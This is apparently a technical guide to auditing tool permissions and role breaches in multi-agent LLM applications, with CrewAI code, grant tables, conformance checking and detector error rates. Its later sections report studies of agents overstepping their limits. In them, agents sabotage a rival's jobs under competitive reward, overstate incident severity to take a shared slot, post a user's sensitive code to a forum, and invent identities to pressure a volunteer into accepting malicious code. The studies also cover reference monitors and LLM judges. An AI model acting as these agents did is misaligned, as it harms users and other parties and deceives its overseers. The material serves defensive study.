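| Where the restriction acts | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role text | Calls that the model avoids when told to | Any call the model makes anyway | Text that may conflict with other instructions |
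| Tools shown to the model | Calls the model wouldn't think of by itself | Guessed or copied tool names, if the program still runs them | A separate list for each agent and task |
| Program that executes calls | Every forbidden call that passes through it | Functions that other code runs directly | A table of grants, and some false refusals |
| Credentials at the endpoint | Every route to the endpoint that needs the credential | Local functions, and credentials that agents share | An account for each agent |

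**Role text** is easy to add and covers things that no tool list can express, such as doing arithmetic without a tool. But its effect varies too much between models and applications to be the only defence.

**Hiding the tool** makes the model less likely to call it and shortens the prompt. The answer in *Tool Best Practice* compares such a tool to a button the model shouldn't push: "it's probably best not to even let it see that button." But the model may still be able to call a hidden tool. After a handoff, for example, the second agent usually reads the whole conversation, including the names and arguments of the first agent's tool calls. It can copy one of those calls, and the copy will run if the application has a shared tool node.

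**The program that executes calls** is the best place for a firm rule. Surapani and colleagues authorize each call when it is made. They apply an old security principle called complete mediation, which requires a check on every attempted access. The alternative is to grant a broad credential when the agent starts and trust everything it does afterwards.

CrewAI has tool call hooks for this purpose, which let the developer's code intercept and control a call. The rule itself can be very short:

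```python
GRANTS = {
    "Manager": {"Delegate work to coworker",
                "Ask question to coworker"},
    "Calculator": {"addition", "subtraction", "multiplication",
                   "division", "evaluate_parentheses"},
}

def may_run(agent, tool):
    return tool in GRANTS.get(agent, set())
```

`GRANTS` is *G* written as code, so this check and the log analysis can use the same table. An agent that isn't in the table gets no tools, which is the safe default. Agent names must match the table exactly. CrewAI ignores capitalization and stray spaces when it looks up a coworker, so a calculator agent declared as " calculator " would receive work from the manager and then fail this check on every call.

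The check also needs the name of the agent making the call. If the application passes the manager's name for a call made by its child agent, the calculator, the program will refuse additions that the calculator is allowed to make. These false refusals are visible, but the same mistake in a log can go unnoticed for months.

**Credentials** still restrict an agent's access when the application has a bug. If the manager's database account can't write to the payments table, the manager can't make a payment through any tool that uses that account. This layer doesn't exist for `addition`, because a call to a local function doesn't go through an endpoint that could reject it. When all agents run in one process with the keys in its environment variables, a tool that can read those variables can use another agent's key.

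Surapani and colleagues also warn against treating a credential as permission. A valid token shows which agent sent a request, but not that anyone authorised that agent to do this particular thing for this user. They describe a tool call by seven elements:

- the chain of people and agents behind it
- the operation
- the target
- the arguments
- the scope of the delegated task
- the time and session
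- the evidence of where the request came from

A tool list specifies only which operations the last agent in the chain may call. If `pay_invoice` is on the list, the agent can pay any invoice, of any amount, at any hour.

A correct effective list is enough for the calculator. For a payment tool, I would want at least the program's check and a separate credential, since each guards against a failure of the other. Role text should still explain the division of work, or the model will waste steps on calls that fail. Surapani and colleagues name run-time enforcement as one of the main unresolved gaps in the field, so a developer shouldn't assume that a framework already provides it.

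### Why a shell makes the list meaningless

A tool list restricts an agent only if each tool on it does something limited. Let *R*(*t*) be the set of operations that an agent can carry out with tool *t*. What the agent can do in total is the union over its list:

*R*(agent) = *R*(*t*₁) ∪ *R*(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ *R*(*t*ₙ)

Removing a tool therefore helps only if no remaining tool covers the same operations. `addition` only adds two numbers, but a shell runs any command on the computer, so it covers almost everything that the process has the rights to do. A manager with a shell can add 1 and 2 with a line of Python, query the database with a command-line client, or send a request to the payment service if it finds the key. Taking `addition` and `pay_invoice` off the manager's list leaves *R*(manager) nearly unchanged.

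These actions are also indistinguishable in the log analysis, because they all appear as the pair (Manager, shell). If the specification grants the manager a shell, *B* is empty whatever the manager does with it. If it doesn't, *B* contains the same pair for a harmless directory listing as for a payment.

Code interpreters, browsers and tools that send arbitrary web requests have the same effect. A database tool that accepts any SQL statement does too, if its account can write as well as read. A tool with a narrow name can also have broad rights. Surapani and colleagues cite research which found that MCP servers frequently run with wide access to the host computer.

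The usual fix is to replace the general tool with narrow ones. An agent that uses a shell only to run tests can have a `run_tests` tool that takes no free-form command. Building narrow tools takes development time, and they don't suit coding agents, whose work is too varied to list in advance. Coding agents have to be restricted through their environment, by running them in a container without network access, under a separate user account, with only the files and credentials the role needs. The auditor then compares the role with what the container permits, because the tool list no longer shows what the agent can do.

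Delegation is a milder kind of general tool. A manager that can delegate to the calculator can get any sum done, as intended. But if it can also delegate to a coworker with a shell, it can indirectly do almost anything. An auditor should therefore record each delegation tool's name and the coworkers it reaches.

### An audit in five steps

**1. Print the effective lists.** Reading the configuration isn't enough, and neither is printing `agent.tools`. CrewAI's *Tools*, a page of its documentation, counts tools as only one of five kinds of capability, alongside MCP servers, app integrations, skills and knowledge. CrewAI's tests contain a better method. They replace the function that executes a task with a dummy and read the tools that the framework was about to pass to it. Adapted for an audit, it looks like this:

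```python
from unittest.mock import patch
from crewai.task import Task
from crewai.tasks.task_output import TaskOutput

dummy = TaskOutput(description="audit", raw="audit", agent="audit")
for task in crew.tasks:
    task.output = dummy

with patch.object(Task, "execute_sync", return_value=dummy) as run:
    crew.kickoff()

for call in run.call_args_list:
    print(call.kwargs["agent"].role)
    for tool in call.kwargs["tools"]:
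        print("  ", tool.name, "|", tool.description)
```

The check runs no tasks, so it is fast and sends no payments. The descriptions of the delegation tools show which coworkers they can reach. For a hierarchical crew, the output also shows whether the manager receives a task's tools in the installed version.

The code misses asynchronous tasks, which CrewAI starts through `execute_async`, and it doesn't reach delegated work. For each worker, the developer should also log the tool definitions during one real delegation. The audit should run in the same environment as production, with the same MCP servers and hosting wrapper.

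**2. Compare each list with the role.** The developer writes down *G* from the role text before looking at the printed lists, since it is tempting to justify a tool that is already there. If the inference about the IBM application is right, its manager would come out like this:

| Tool on the manager's effective list | Granted by its role? |
|---|---|
| `Delegate work to coworker` | Yes |
| `Ask question to coworker` | Yes |
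| `addition`, `subtraction`, `multiplication`, `division` | No |
| `evaluate_parentheses` | No |

The five maths tools make up the manager's part of *E* \ *G*. The opposite difference, *G* \ *E*, is also worth computing because it contains tools that a role needs but the agent doesn't have. For example, if a calculator lacks `division`, that may be why another agent does the division.

**3. The developer removes each excess tool at its source.** If a tool comes from a task, the developer has to remove it from the task, because emptying the agent's list won't help. Tools from an MCP server need a filter, and a code interpreter needs its flag switched off. If two agents work on the same task and need different tools, the developer can split the task. After these changes, the developer has to repeat step 1, because a task whose tool list has been emptied may take on the assigned agent's tools.

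**4. Attempt a forbidden call.** Asking the manager to add two numbers is a weak test. If it declines, the developer learns only that the model followed its instructions this time, not whether the program would have refused the call. A better test replaces the manager's model with a scripted stand-in, which is possible because CrewAI supports custom models. The stand-in always requests `addition` with two fixed numbers, then writes a final answer.

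The request should fail. CrewAI records a failure when an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, and lists it in the result under `tool_failures`. What happens next depends on a setting with three values:

| Policy | Effect of a failed call |
|---|---|
| `ignore` | CrewAI records nothing and carries on |
| `warn` (the default) | CrewAI records the failure and carries on |
| `raise` | CrewAI records the failure and aborts the run |

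A tool's setting overrides the task's, which overrides the agent's, which overrides the crew's. A stray `ignore` at any level can hide the refusal that the test is meant to detect. Setting `warn` is enough for the test.

Two things can make this test misleading. CrewAI's agents share a cache of tool results, so if the calculator has already added the same numbers, a permitted call might return the stored answer without running the function. The developer should use numbers that no earlier call has used. The developer should also run the same scripted request through the calculator and confirm that it succeeds, because a misspelt tool name could also make the manager's call fail.

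CrewAI doesn't use the text a tool returns to determine whether the call failed, so it can record an outside service's refusal as a success. Its documentation gives the example of the chat service Slack, which can return a success code and put the error in the body of the message. In such cases, the tool's author has to make the tool return a `ToolFailure` object for CrewAI to record a failure. For a payment tool, the developer should run the test against a trial account and check there that no money moved.

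**5. The developer should run the application again and repeat the log analysis.** Because *E* \ *G* is empty, *B* should be empty too. If it isn't, either the log records the wrong caller or the printed lists were incomplete, and the fault needs fixing before anyone relies on the audit. The developer should also check that the calculator still makes its calls and that the answer is right.

Any change to the crew, its tasks, the framework version or an attached server can alter the effective lists. With the output of step 1 saved in version control, an automatic test can print the lists before each release, compare them with the saved copy and stop the release if an unapproved tool has appeared.

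## Checking many runs against the specification

Even with a correct tool list, an agent may skip a required call or make calls in the wrong order, and a new model version can change how often this happens. To catch such changes, a developer can check each run against the specification when the run finishes, instead of auditing the application once.

Comparing observed and granted pairs is the easiest check to automate. A scheduled program can run it on new rows of the event log, and should store the model, prompt and framework versions with each result. If the manager's additions rise from one in 1,000 runs to one in 50 on the day of a model update, the developer can investigate the update first.

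### Replaying a run

Conformance checking, a technique from process mining, can detect missing calls and calls made in the wrong order, which pairs don't show. It compares each run with a model of allowed behaviour and reports missing, inserted and misplaced steps. The usual method finds the allowed sequence most similar to the run and counts the steps that don't match as deviations.

The specification of IBM's calculator application calls for multiplication, division, addition and subtraction, in that order and all by the calculator. Here are three invented runs, with C for the calculator and M for the manager:

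| Run | Calls | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C: multiplication, C: division, M: addition, C: subtraction | C: addition missing, M: addition inserted |
| 2 | C: multiplication, C: division, C: subtraction | C: addition missing |
| 3 | C: addition, C: multiplication, C: division, C: subtraction | C: addition misplaced |

Run 1 contains a breach of responsibility, which a comparison of pairs would also find. In run 2, some agent probably added 1 and 2 without a tool. A log of tool calls can't show that directly, but the missing addition call is a good clue.

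Run 3 is harmless, because the addition doesn't need the result of the multiplication or the division. If the model of allowed behaviour required only that each step follow the steps whose results it uses, it would accept three orders. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating compliance tests, takes this approach. Its checks require or forbid particular calls and fix their order only when one call depends on another.

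### Deviations in a coffee shop

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) applied conformance checking to a simulated coffee shop. The researchers, who work at the software company SAP, built four GPT-4.1 agents to handle orders, stock, drinks and customer service. Eighteen practitioners used the system for an hour and produced 371 cases, each a single conversation. The log used a standard process-mining format, so existing software could analyse it.

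In the resulting map, the order agent handed work to the inventory agent 191 times and to the customer service agent 66 times, and the inventory agent handed it to the barista agent 180 times. Conformance checking then found cases where the order agent left out `calculate_total`. The barista agent skipped `estimate_prep_time` and later inserted a call to `remake_order_item`.

These deviations probably aren't breaches of responsibility, since estimating a waiting time and remaking a drink both sound like a barista's work. So a comparison of pairs would have missed them. They can still matter more than a manager adding two numbers, for example if a customer never receives a total.

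Vu and colleagues don't report how many of the 371 cases contained a violation, and that count would mean little because they deliberately induced some of the failures. In one group of similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. Of the practitioners, 78 percent picked this comparison of variants as a valuable view, while 44 percent picked compliance. Comparing variants doesn't require a specification, but it can't show which variant is right.

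Treating a whole conversation as one case can cause false alarms. If a customer orders an espresso and then asks for a refund on yesterday's latte, the replay mixes two processes and reports steps that seem out of place. The researchers' framework assumes one topic per conversation and can't split a case, so a developer should start a new case for each request.

### Rules that a person writes

Conformance checking is only as good as the model of allowed behaviour. A developer can write that model by hand, learn it from past runs or leave the judgement to a language model.

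Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, express rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. One of their examples is:

G(search → F cite)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so every search must eventually lead to a citation. Other rules can forbid a tool, limit the number of calls or require an argument to match an earlier result. An ordinary program checks the rules, so the same run always gets the same verdict.

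The program can check a run after it finishes or check each call before it executes. In the calculator application, it could immediately block an addition by the manager. It could not enforce "the calculator eventually subtracts" in the same way, because the calculator may still subtract at any point before the run ends.

Two details need care when a developer applies this to roles. Elkoussy and Perez record each call's tool, arguments, result and position, but not the agent, so the developer has to combine agent and tool into one name first. They also summarise a run in a score:

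compliance = 1 − (weight of violated rules / weight of all rules)

In one of their examples, the weights add up to 46.5. If a ban on the manager's additions had a weight of 1 in such a set, breaking it would lower the score only to about 0.98. An auditor should therefore look at the result for each rule, which the program also reports.

The researchers tested seven models on 12 kinds of task, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. Every model had the most trouble keeping calls in the right overall order. Blocking a forbidden call and warning the agent improved compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave the worst results for four models because the agents had no chance to recover. A developer who is unsure about a rule should probably begin with warnings.

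These figures measure how well agents follow rules, not how well the rules detect breaches. A deterministic rule catches every logged violation of itself, so detection errors typically come from mistakes in the rule. If the developer forgets to forbid the manager from calling `evaluate_parentheses`, the check will miss that call. A rule that is too strict will cause false alarms. In the experiment, a program derived the rules from one correct run per task, and rules made that way could flag run 3 above.

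### Checks based on common failures

Writing rules for every application takes time. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a general list of ten ways agents fail, such as repeating a step or stopping too early. It turns each into an invariant, a condition that should hold in every run, and a language model judges whether the condition holds.

The AgentScope system first converts a run into a graph in which each step is labeled with the agent's role, purpose and action. It then checks each invariant against the relevant steps, collects possible failures, and picks the one that best explains why the task went wrong.

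Three of the invariants come close to covering a breach of responsibility, but the calculator's manager might pass all of them:

- One compares the final output with the agent's instructions, including its role. The manager's output would simply be the correct answer, 0.6.
- Another looks for calls to tools that aren't on the list. The maths tools were probably on the manager's effective list.
- A third asks whether a call fits the purpose of the step before it. If the manager has just decided to add 1 and 2, `addition` fits perfectly.

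A developer could add an invariant that an agent may call only the tools the specification grants it. Checking this requires only the table of grants, not a language model.

Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 184 human-annotated failed runs and 303 runs into which they had injected a failure. On the injected failures, it found the exact step in 30 to 35 percent of runs, depending on the model. Simpler prompts that showed a model the whole run at once found it in at most about 3 percent. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, AgentScope's suggested failure types included the right one about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for a simple language-model judge. On the annotated runs, its advantage was smaller, and with GPT-5.1 it did no better than prompting the model to examine the run step by step.

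AgentScope's most common error is picking the wrong mistake from a series of connected ones. Some of these errors reflect different definitions, because the annotators usually marked the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one. All the test runs had failed, so the results don't show how often it would flag a good run. It is also slow for continuous use. In a sample of 20 runs, checking a four-step run took about 25 seconds and a 120-step run about 750. At 25 seconds each, 10,000 short runs would take about 69 hours to check, although a developer could run many checks in parallel.

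### Profiles learned from past runs

A profile of normal behaviour avoids the need to write rules. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) records the calls between an agent and its tools during runs assumed to be normal. It arranges the tools in levels by order of use and cuts each run into short sequences. A language model then summarises when each sequence is appropriate, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to the orthopaedics department. A new run raises an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions.

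The researchers tested this on a clinic's triage agent and a company's purchasing agent, generating 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs used unfamiliar sequences, and the other half looked familiar but had the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

With the profile, DeepSeek-V3 caught 96.3 percent of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3 percent of the abnormal purchasing runs, compared with 77.7 and 75.7 percent without it. In the purchasing data, all five models tested with the profile caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences, but each missed between 20 and 86 of the familiar sequences with the wrong content. In a separate test at a technology company, the system detected 132 of 140 sequences that an internal team had altered.

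The main weakness is the assumption that past runs were normal. In the calculator application, the manager used maths tools in more than half of the 290 runs, so a profile learned from those runs would include the manager's additions as normal. Even one such run could have this effect, because the structural check tests only whether a sequence has appeared before, and the program never removes a learned relationship when it gets new data. If the manager had done every addition, the profile might raise an alarm the first time the manager correctly delegated one.

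Before training a profile, a developer should compare the past runs with the table of grants and remove any run that contains a breach. Liu and colleagues recorded only tools, so the profile also needs the agent's name in each step. The remaining runs may still contain problems that the table can't show.

### When the specification has two readings

A language model can also judge behaviour by reading the specification directly, but the specification may not make clear what the agent should do. David and colleagues, whose method repairs prompts by comparing repeated runs, give the example of an access-control agent. The agent can call one helper to check whether a user is authorised and another to check whether the user is trusted. Its prompt says to "Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted."

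The test user, Trudy, was authorised but untrusted. Trudy gets in under a rule that rejects only users who fail both checks, but not under one that rejects users who fail either. Of 100 runs asking the agent about Trudy, 98 were valid. The largest group of answers, 58, followed the first rule, while 37 were refusals.

The researchers wanted a rejection, but the prompt alone didn't make that clear. A language model checking these runs might choose either reading and flag the runs that followed the other one as violations. Its verdicts could also change between checks; *MANTRA* notes that such judges are inconsistent.

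The method instead uses the disagreement to find the unclear sentence. After a person chose the desired group of answers, a decision tree found the wording that distinguished it from the others. The decisive correction told the agent to refuse if either condition was true. Accuracy rose from 50 percent to between 86 and 99 percent, depending on the model.

This method repairs specifications rather than detecting breaches, so it has no detection rate. It can also miss gaps that matter for roles. Because it treats instructions as text and can't represent numbers, it wouldn't notice that a prompt omits the amount above which a payment needs approval.

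When the method learns from successful and failed runs instead of a person's choice, it can also overlook faults that don't make runs fail. On a fact-checking benchmark, one step repeated an earlier step's work in 80 percent of failed runs and 92 percent of successful ones, so the method would hardly learn to discourage the repetition. It might similarly accept a manager that does the calculator's work, as long as the sums are right.

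The choice between these sources matters most when behaviour changes or was wrong from the start. Here is how each would probably treat three invented cases:

| Case | Written rules | Learned profile | Language model's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager has always done some additions | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm, if the model notices the ban |
| The manager starts adding after a model update | Alarm | Alarm, if past runs were clean | Alarm, if the model notices the ban |
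| The calculator uses a new but valid order | False alarm, if the rules fix the order | Possible false alarm | Probably no alarm |

Written rules are the best starting point for detecting breaches of responsibility. A profile is more useful for detecting unusual behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, and a language model is more useful for finding passages that need clarifying.

### Why most alarms can be false

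Detectors that look accurate in a test can be frustrating in production, where breaches are rare. Suppose an application makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are breaches. A detector catches 90 percent of the breaches but also flags 1 percent of the proper calls:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Proper call | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

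Only 9 of the 109 alarms are real, or about one in twelve. Catching all 10 breaches would barely raise that share, since 100 of the 110 alarms would still be false. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 percent would raise it much more, to 9 of 19 alarms.

Alarms are less likely to be correct when abnormal runs are rare. With DeepSeek-V3, 96.7 percent of TraceAegis's alarms on the clinic data were correct, but half of the runs in that test were abnormal. The reported figures imply about 10 false alarms among the 300 normal runs. If only 10 of 10,000 runs were abnormal, the same error rates would produce about 333 false alarms and 10 real ones, so fewer than 3 percent of alarms would be correct.

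*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a system that traces where a proposed action came from before allowing it. Its average error rate on misaligned runs was 2.1 percent on one benchmark and 18.7 percent on another, compared with 44.3 and 32.4 percent for a simpler check. A developer would also need the error rate on proper runs to estimate the number of false alarms.

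The table of grants largely avoids the problem. If the table is right and the log names the correct callers, a lookup finds all 10 breaches and flags none of the 9,990 proper calls. A developer should run the lookup first and use less exact checks only for what it can't detect, such as a missing step or a permitted tool used on the wrong task. Grouping alarms by agent, tool and preceding error also saves work, since a hundred false alarms may have only three or four causes.

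Missed breaches are harder to count. In the example, one breach is among the 9,891 calls that raised no alarm, and a random sample of 300 would include it about 3 percent of the time. Planting breaches in a test copy of the application works better. The developer can have a scripted manager call `addition` 100 times, mix these runs with normal ones and count how many of the planted breaches the detector finds. Real breaches may be less obvious, so this test probably overestimates the share of them that the detector would find.

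### Sorting alarms by cause

The developer should first check that the log names the right caller. If the alarm is real, the surrounding rows and the specification usually point to a cause:

| What the developer finds | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions conflict, or careful readers disagree about the role | Faulty specification | Rewrite the text and update the table of grants |
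| The effective list contains a tool that the role doesn't include | Faulty tool list | Remove the tool at its source |
| A delegation call failed shortly before | Failed delegation | Repair the delegation tool or the coworker's name |
| The text is clear and delegation worked, but the agent made the call anyway | Model ignoring its role | Refuse the call in the program, then test a clearer prompt or another model |

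One alarm can match several rows. A faulty list explains how a breach was possible, but not why the agent made the call. The calculator's manager probably had both a faulty list and conflicting instructions. Removing the tools would have stopped the breach, but the conflicting instructions might still have led to failed calls.

To decide that a model ignored its role, a developer mostly has to rule out other causes. One is an attack, so the developer should check whether the agent had read an outside document containing instructions. If the cause is still unclear, replaying the step with one suspected cause removed gives better evidence than reading the agent's explanation. Some models don't give an explanation, as Vu and colleagues point out, so their logs may show that an agent deviated but not why.

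*SHIELDA* lists four ways to handle role violations with different causes. Stating roles explicitly in the system prompt addresses a faulty specification. Enforcing boundaries between agents addresses a faulty tool list. If the model ignores its role, developers can add a separate layer that verifies roles, or use reinforcement learning that rewards the model for following its role. Few developers can retrain the model they use, so the verification layer is usually more practical. None of the four methods would repair a broken delegation tool.

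The paper's definition of a role violation also includes failing to do one's own job. In its example, a navigator agent finds a solution but doesn't report it to the planner, which then does something unrelated. Comparing pairs can't detect this failure, but conformance checking might if the specification requires a message at that point.

After an alarm, the developer may also need to undo what the agent did. *SHIELDA* describes 48 response patterns, each combining an immediate action, a decision to continue, skip or abort, and a way, if any, to restore the earlier state. One pattern checks whether an agent is suited to its role, aborts the current task and restores nothing. That is fine if the manager only added numbers, but if it has already made a payment, the developer needs a pattern that brings in a person and reverses the transaction.

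The paper's case study shows why the step that raises an alarm may not be the one to fix. A coding agent had to add a reviewer to a proposed change on GitHub. It planned to edit its own automation file, but GitHub rejected the edit because the agent lacked permission, so retrying would have failed too. The researchers traced the file's name back through the log to the agent's plan, added a ban on editing such files to the prompt, and ran the agent again. This time the agent found a permitted way to request the review.

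This was a single case, with a prompt designed to cause the error, and the researchers analyzed the log by hand. But reading the log backwards from the alarm also works for breaches of responsibility. After the repair, the developer can keep the saved run as a test and replay it whenever the model, prompt or framework changes.

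## Breaches by agents that were granted the tool

Checking calls against a table of grants won't catch an agent that uses a granted tool on another agent's work, or for somebody who had no right to ask. Such a call isn't a breach of responsibility in the sense used so far, because the pair of agent and tool is in *G*, but it can do just as much damage. To find these calls, an auditor has to know whose resource each call touched and who requested the call.

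### Permission and assignment

Take the two calculator agents that each have one invoice to total. Suppose both may call `save_total`, which writes the result into the accounts:

| Caller | Tool | Invoice | Invoice assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator A | `save_total` | 17 | Calculator A |
| Calculator A | `save_total` | 18 | Calculator B |

Both rows contain the same agent and tool. To tell the rows apart, the auditor needs the invoice number and a delegation record, which is a written statement of which agent has which task or resource.

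In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Shravya Kanchi turns this into a definition. Let *P* be the set of actions that the software permits, and *D* the smaller set that the agent's assignment covers. A violation is an action in *P* \ *D* that changes something. For each row of the log, a program checks three conditions:

- The software permitted the action.
- The delegation record doesn't give the resource to the calling agent.
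- The action changed the state of that resource.

The program uses no language model, and it doesn't infer who owns a resource from its name or guess what the agent intended. The third condition excludes calls that only read a resource, because they change nothing. If Calculator A had only looked at invoice 18 and added up its lines, the program would not count the call. An auditor worried about confidential files would have to drop that condition.

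### What made agents interfere with each other

Kanchi tested how often agents use a tool they were granted for work outside their assignment, using a simulated release system. Two agents running on the same model each had to get a software release through a series of jobs by round 12, and both depended on the same pool of machines. Their role let them cancel or restart any job in the project, but the delegation record assigned each agent only its own release. Nobody told them to interfere, and there was no attacker.

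The experiment varied three things, with two settings each:

- The reward depended either on the agent's own result or on how far it was ahead of the other agent.
- The list of possible actions shown to the agent either included the action against the other release or left it out.
- The prompt either stated what that action would achieve or didn't.

The competitive reward made interference profitable. With *S*ᵢ for the agent's own score, *S*ⱼ for the other agent's score and λ for the degree of competition, the reward was:

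*R* = (1 − λ) · *S*ᵢ + λ · (50 + (*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ) / 2)

Suppose λ is 1 and one agent is heading for a score of 0 while the other is heading for 100. The first agent's reward will be 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If it cancels the other agent's job, both scores are 0 and its reward rises to 50.

Kanchi ran 52 episodes of each of the eight combinations on three models. The table shows how many episodes contained a crossing, meaning an action against the other agent's release:

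| Reward | Action listed? | Payoff stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent breached its role when the list left out the action, even though the tool for it was available. When the action was listed, agents facing both competition and a stated payoff breached their role in up to 52 of 52 episodes. Under competition, stating the payoff made a statistically significant difference for all three models, while competition alone did so only for Sonnet 4.5.

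The effective tool list was therefore the same in the combinations with no crossings and in the one with 52. A developer who audits only tool lists would miss what caused the difference, so the log should also record the options that the prompt presented to the agent. Some frameworks list every available action for convenience. Kanchi also notes that a malicious insider could lengthen that list on purpose, and in the log the agent would then appear to misbehave on its own.

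The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. In 347 of 396 crossings in the release system, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent.

The zero counts are slightly less reliable than they appear. GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of the combinations where the action was not listed, so some of its apparent restraint was only a failure to respond. In an earlier test with only ten episodes per condition, Kanchi's results table shows one GLM-5 crossing without the action on the list, although the text says there were none. It is also unclear what the agents gave up by interfering. A simulation showed that the trailing agent could finish its release legitimately, but it never did so in 1,247 episodes.

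### Why the newer models refused

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never overstepped their role in 100 episodes, while older models did so in nine out of ten episodes in one test. The 100 episodes pool both models and several conditions, including 20 episodes in which the action was not listed. Each newer model had only ten episodes in the condition behind the nine-in-ten figure, where the action was listed and its effect stated. Zero breaches in ten episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 percent.

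The reasons they gave for refusing are less reassuring for anyone who relies on roles. About 88 percent of the refusals mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28 percent mentioned ownership or scope. A keyword search sorted the reasons, with some checks by hand, and a refusal could count in both groups. Sonnet 5.5, for example, called sabotage "a tempting shortcut" but rejected it because it would harm the other participant. An agent with that motive might still take over a colleague's invoice if it thought that would help. Opus 5.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes its refusals harder to interpret.

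### A monitor and a judge

Kanchi tried to stop the crossings from outside in a second simulation. Two AI agents acting as security analysts each had to resolve their own incident before a deadline, and both needed to hold the same escalation slot to do it. The schedule left enough time for both, so a missed deadline was avoidable.

One defence was a reference monitor, a program outside the model that checks every call against fixed rules before it runs. It refused any action on an incident that the delegation record didn't assign to the caller. The other was a judge, a smaller language model that saw the caller, the call and the delegation record, and then allowed or refused the call. Each cell below gives the episodes with a crossing, followed by those in which the other agent missed its deadline, out of 40:

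| Defence | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 0 | 27 / 15 | 24 / 14 |
| Reference monitor | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Judge | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

No crossings occurred with the monitor, but this is weak evidence that it works, because it blocks the same actions that the detector counts as crossings. The stronger evidence is that, with the monitor, both agents met their deadlines in all 40 episodes on every model. Without a defence, both met them in only 16 episodes on Sonnet 4.5 and 21 on DeepSeek.

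By the study's main definition, the judge blocked no legitimate calls. But in a separate demonstration it blocked a call that would have helped the other agent, apparently because the call named that agent's incident. The judge took a median of 0.82 seconds per check, with 10 to 30 checks per episode, while the monitor added no noticeable delay. The monitor is the better choice when a clear delegation record exists.

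Neither defence could stop an agent from lying about its own work. The escalation slot went to the incident with the highest severity, so an agent could take the slot from the other agent by overstating its own incident's severity. Agents misreported severity in this way five times with a defence switched on, and one of those misreports made the other agent miss its deadline, which was the only miss in the judge's row.

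An agent that misreports an incident's severity uses a permitted tool on its own incident, and only the value it enters is false. To catch this, a program would have to compare the reported severity with a figure the agent can't edit, such as one from the system that raised the incident.

The simulations had only two agents and a deliberately clean delegation record. Real records can be out of date or list a team instead of an agent, and Kanchi didn't test either problem. Crashes also destroyed the partial logs of some Sonnet 4.5 episodes, so the number of crossings without a defence may be slightly too low.

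### Overstepping without a rival

Kanchi's agents had a competitor and often a reward for beating it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ordinary situation, in which one agent works for one user. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents doing more than a user had asked.

In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. Each task has success criteria and a separate list of actions that exceed the request. The test environment doesn't block those actions, so the agent has to avoid them on its own.

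Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 percent of the study's 6,864 runs, which covered four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one of GLM 5.3. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was 19.1 percent, so a correct result is almost no evidence that the agent stayed within its limits. More reasoning effort made no overall difference to the rate.

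The researchers also compared matched versions of the same tasks:

| What differed between the versions | Rate of overstepping |
|---|---|
| The forbidden action caused direct harm | 17.9% |
| It caused no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Hidden malicious instructions pushed the agent | 17.6% |
| An ordinary pressure of the task pushed it | 23.5% |

The difference between the last two rows is statistically significant, so a defence that detects only attacks would miss a large part of the problem. The difference between the first two rows is significant only for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If agents held back only to avoid harm, they should overstep much more often when no harm would follow, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so at nearly equal rates in both cases (16.3 and 16.8 percent). This is somewhat reassuring about the reasons Kanchi's newer Claude models gave, although the models and tests were different.

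The researchers built every task around a known temptation, so the rate of one run in five does not predict how often agents overstep in everyday use. On the other hand, their judge counted only the actions listed for each task, so it may have missed others. The judge was a language model, and its verdicts on overstepping matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. Asking may not itself prevent overstepping, since cautious agents may be more likely both to ask questions and to stay within their limits. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask less often when acting than their own judgments suggest they should. For payments or deletions, a developer should therefore have the program ask for approval instead of letting the agent decide whether to ask.

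The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. One agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of their test environment.

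### The confused deputy

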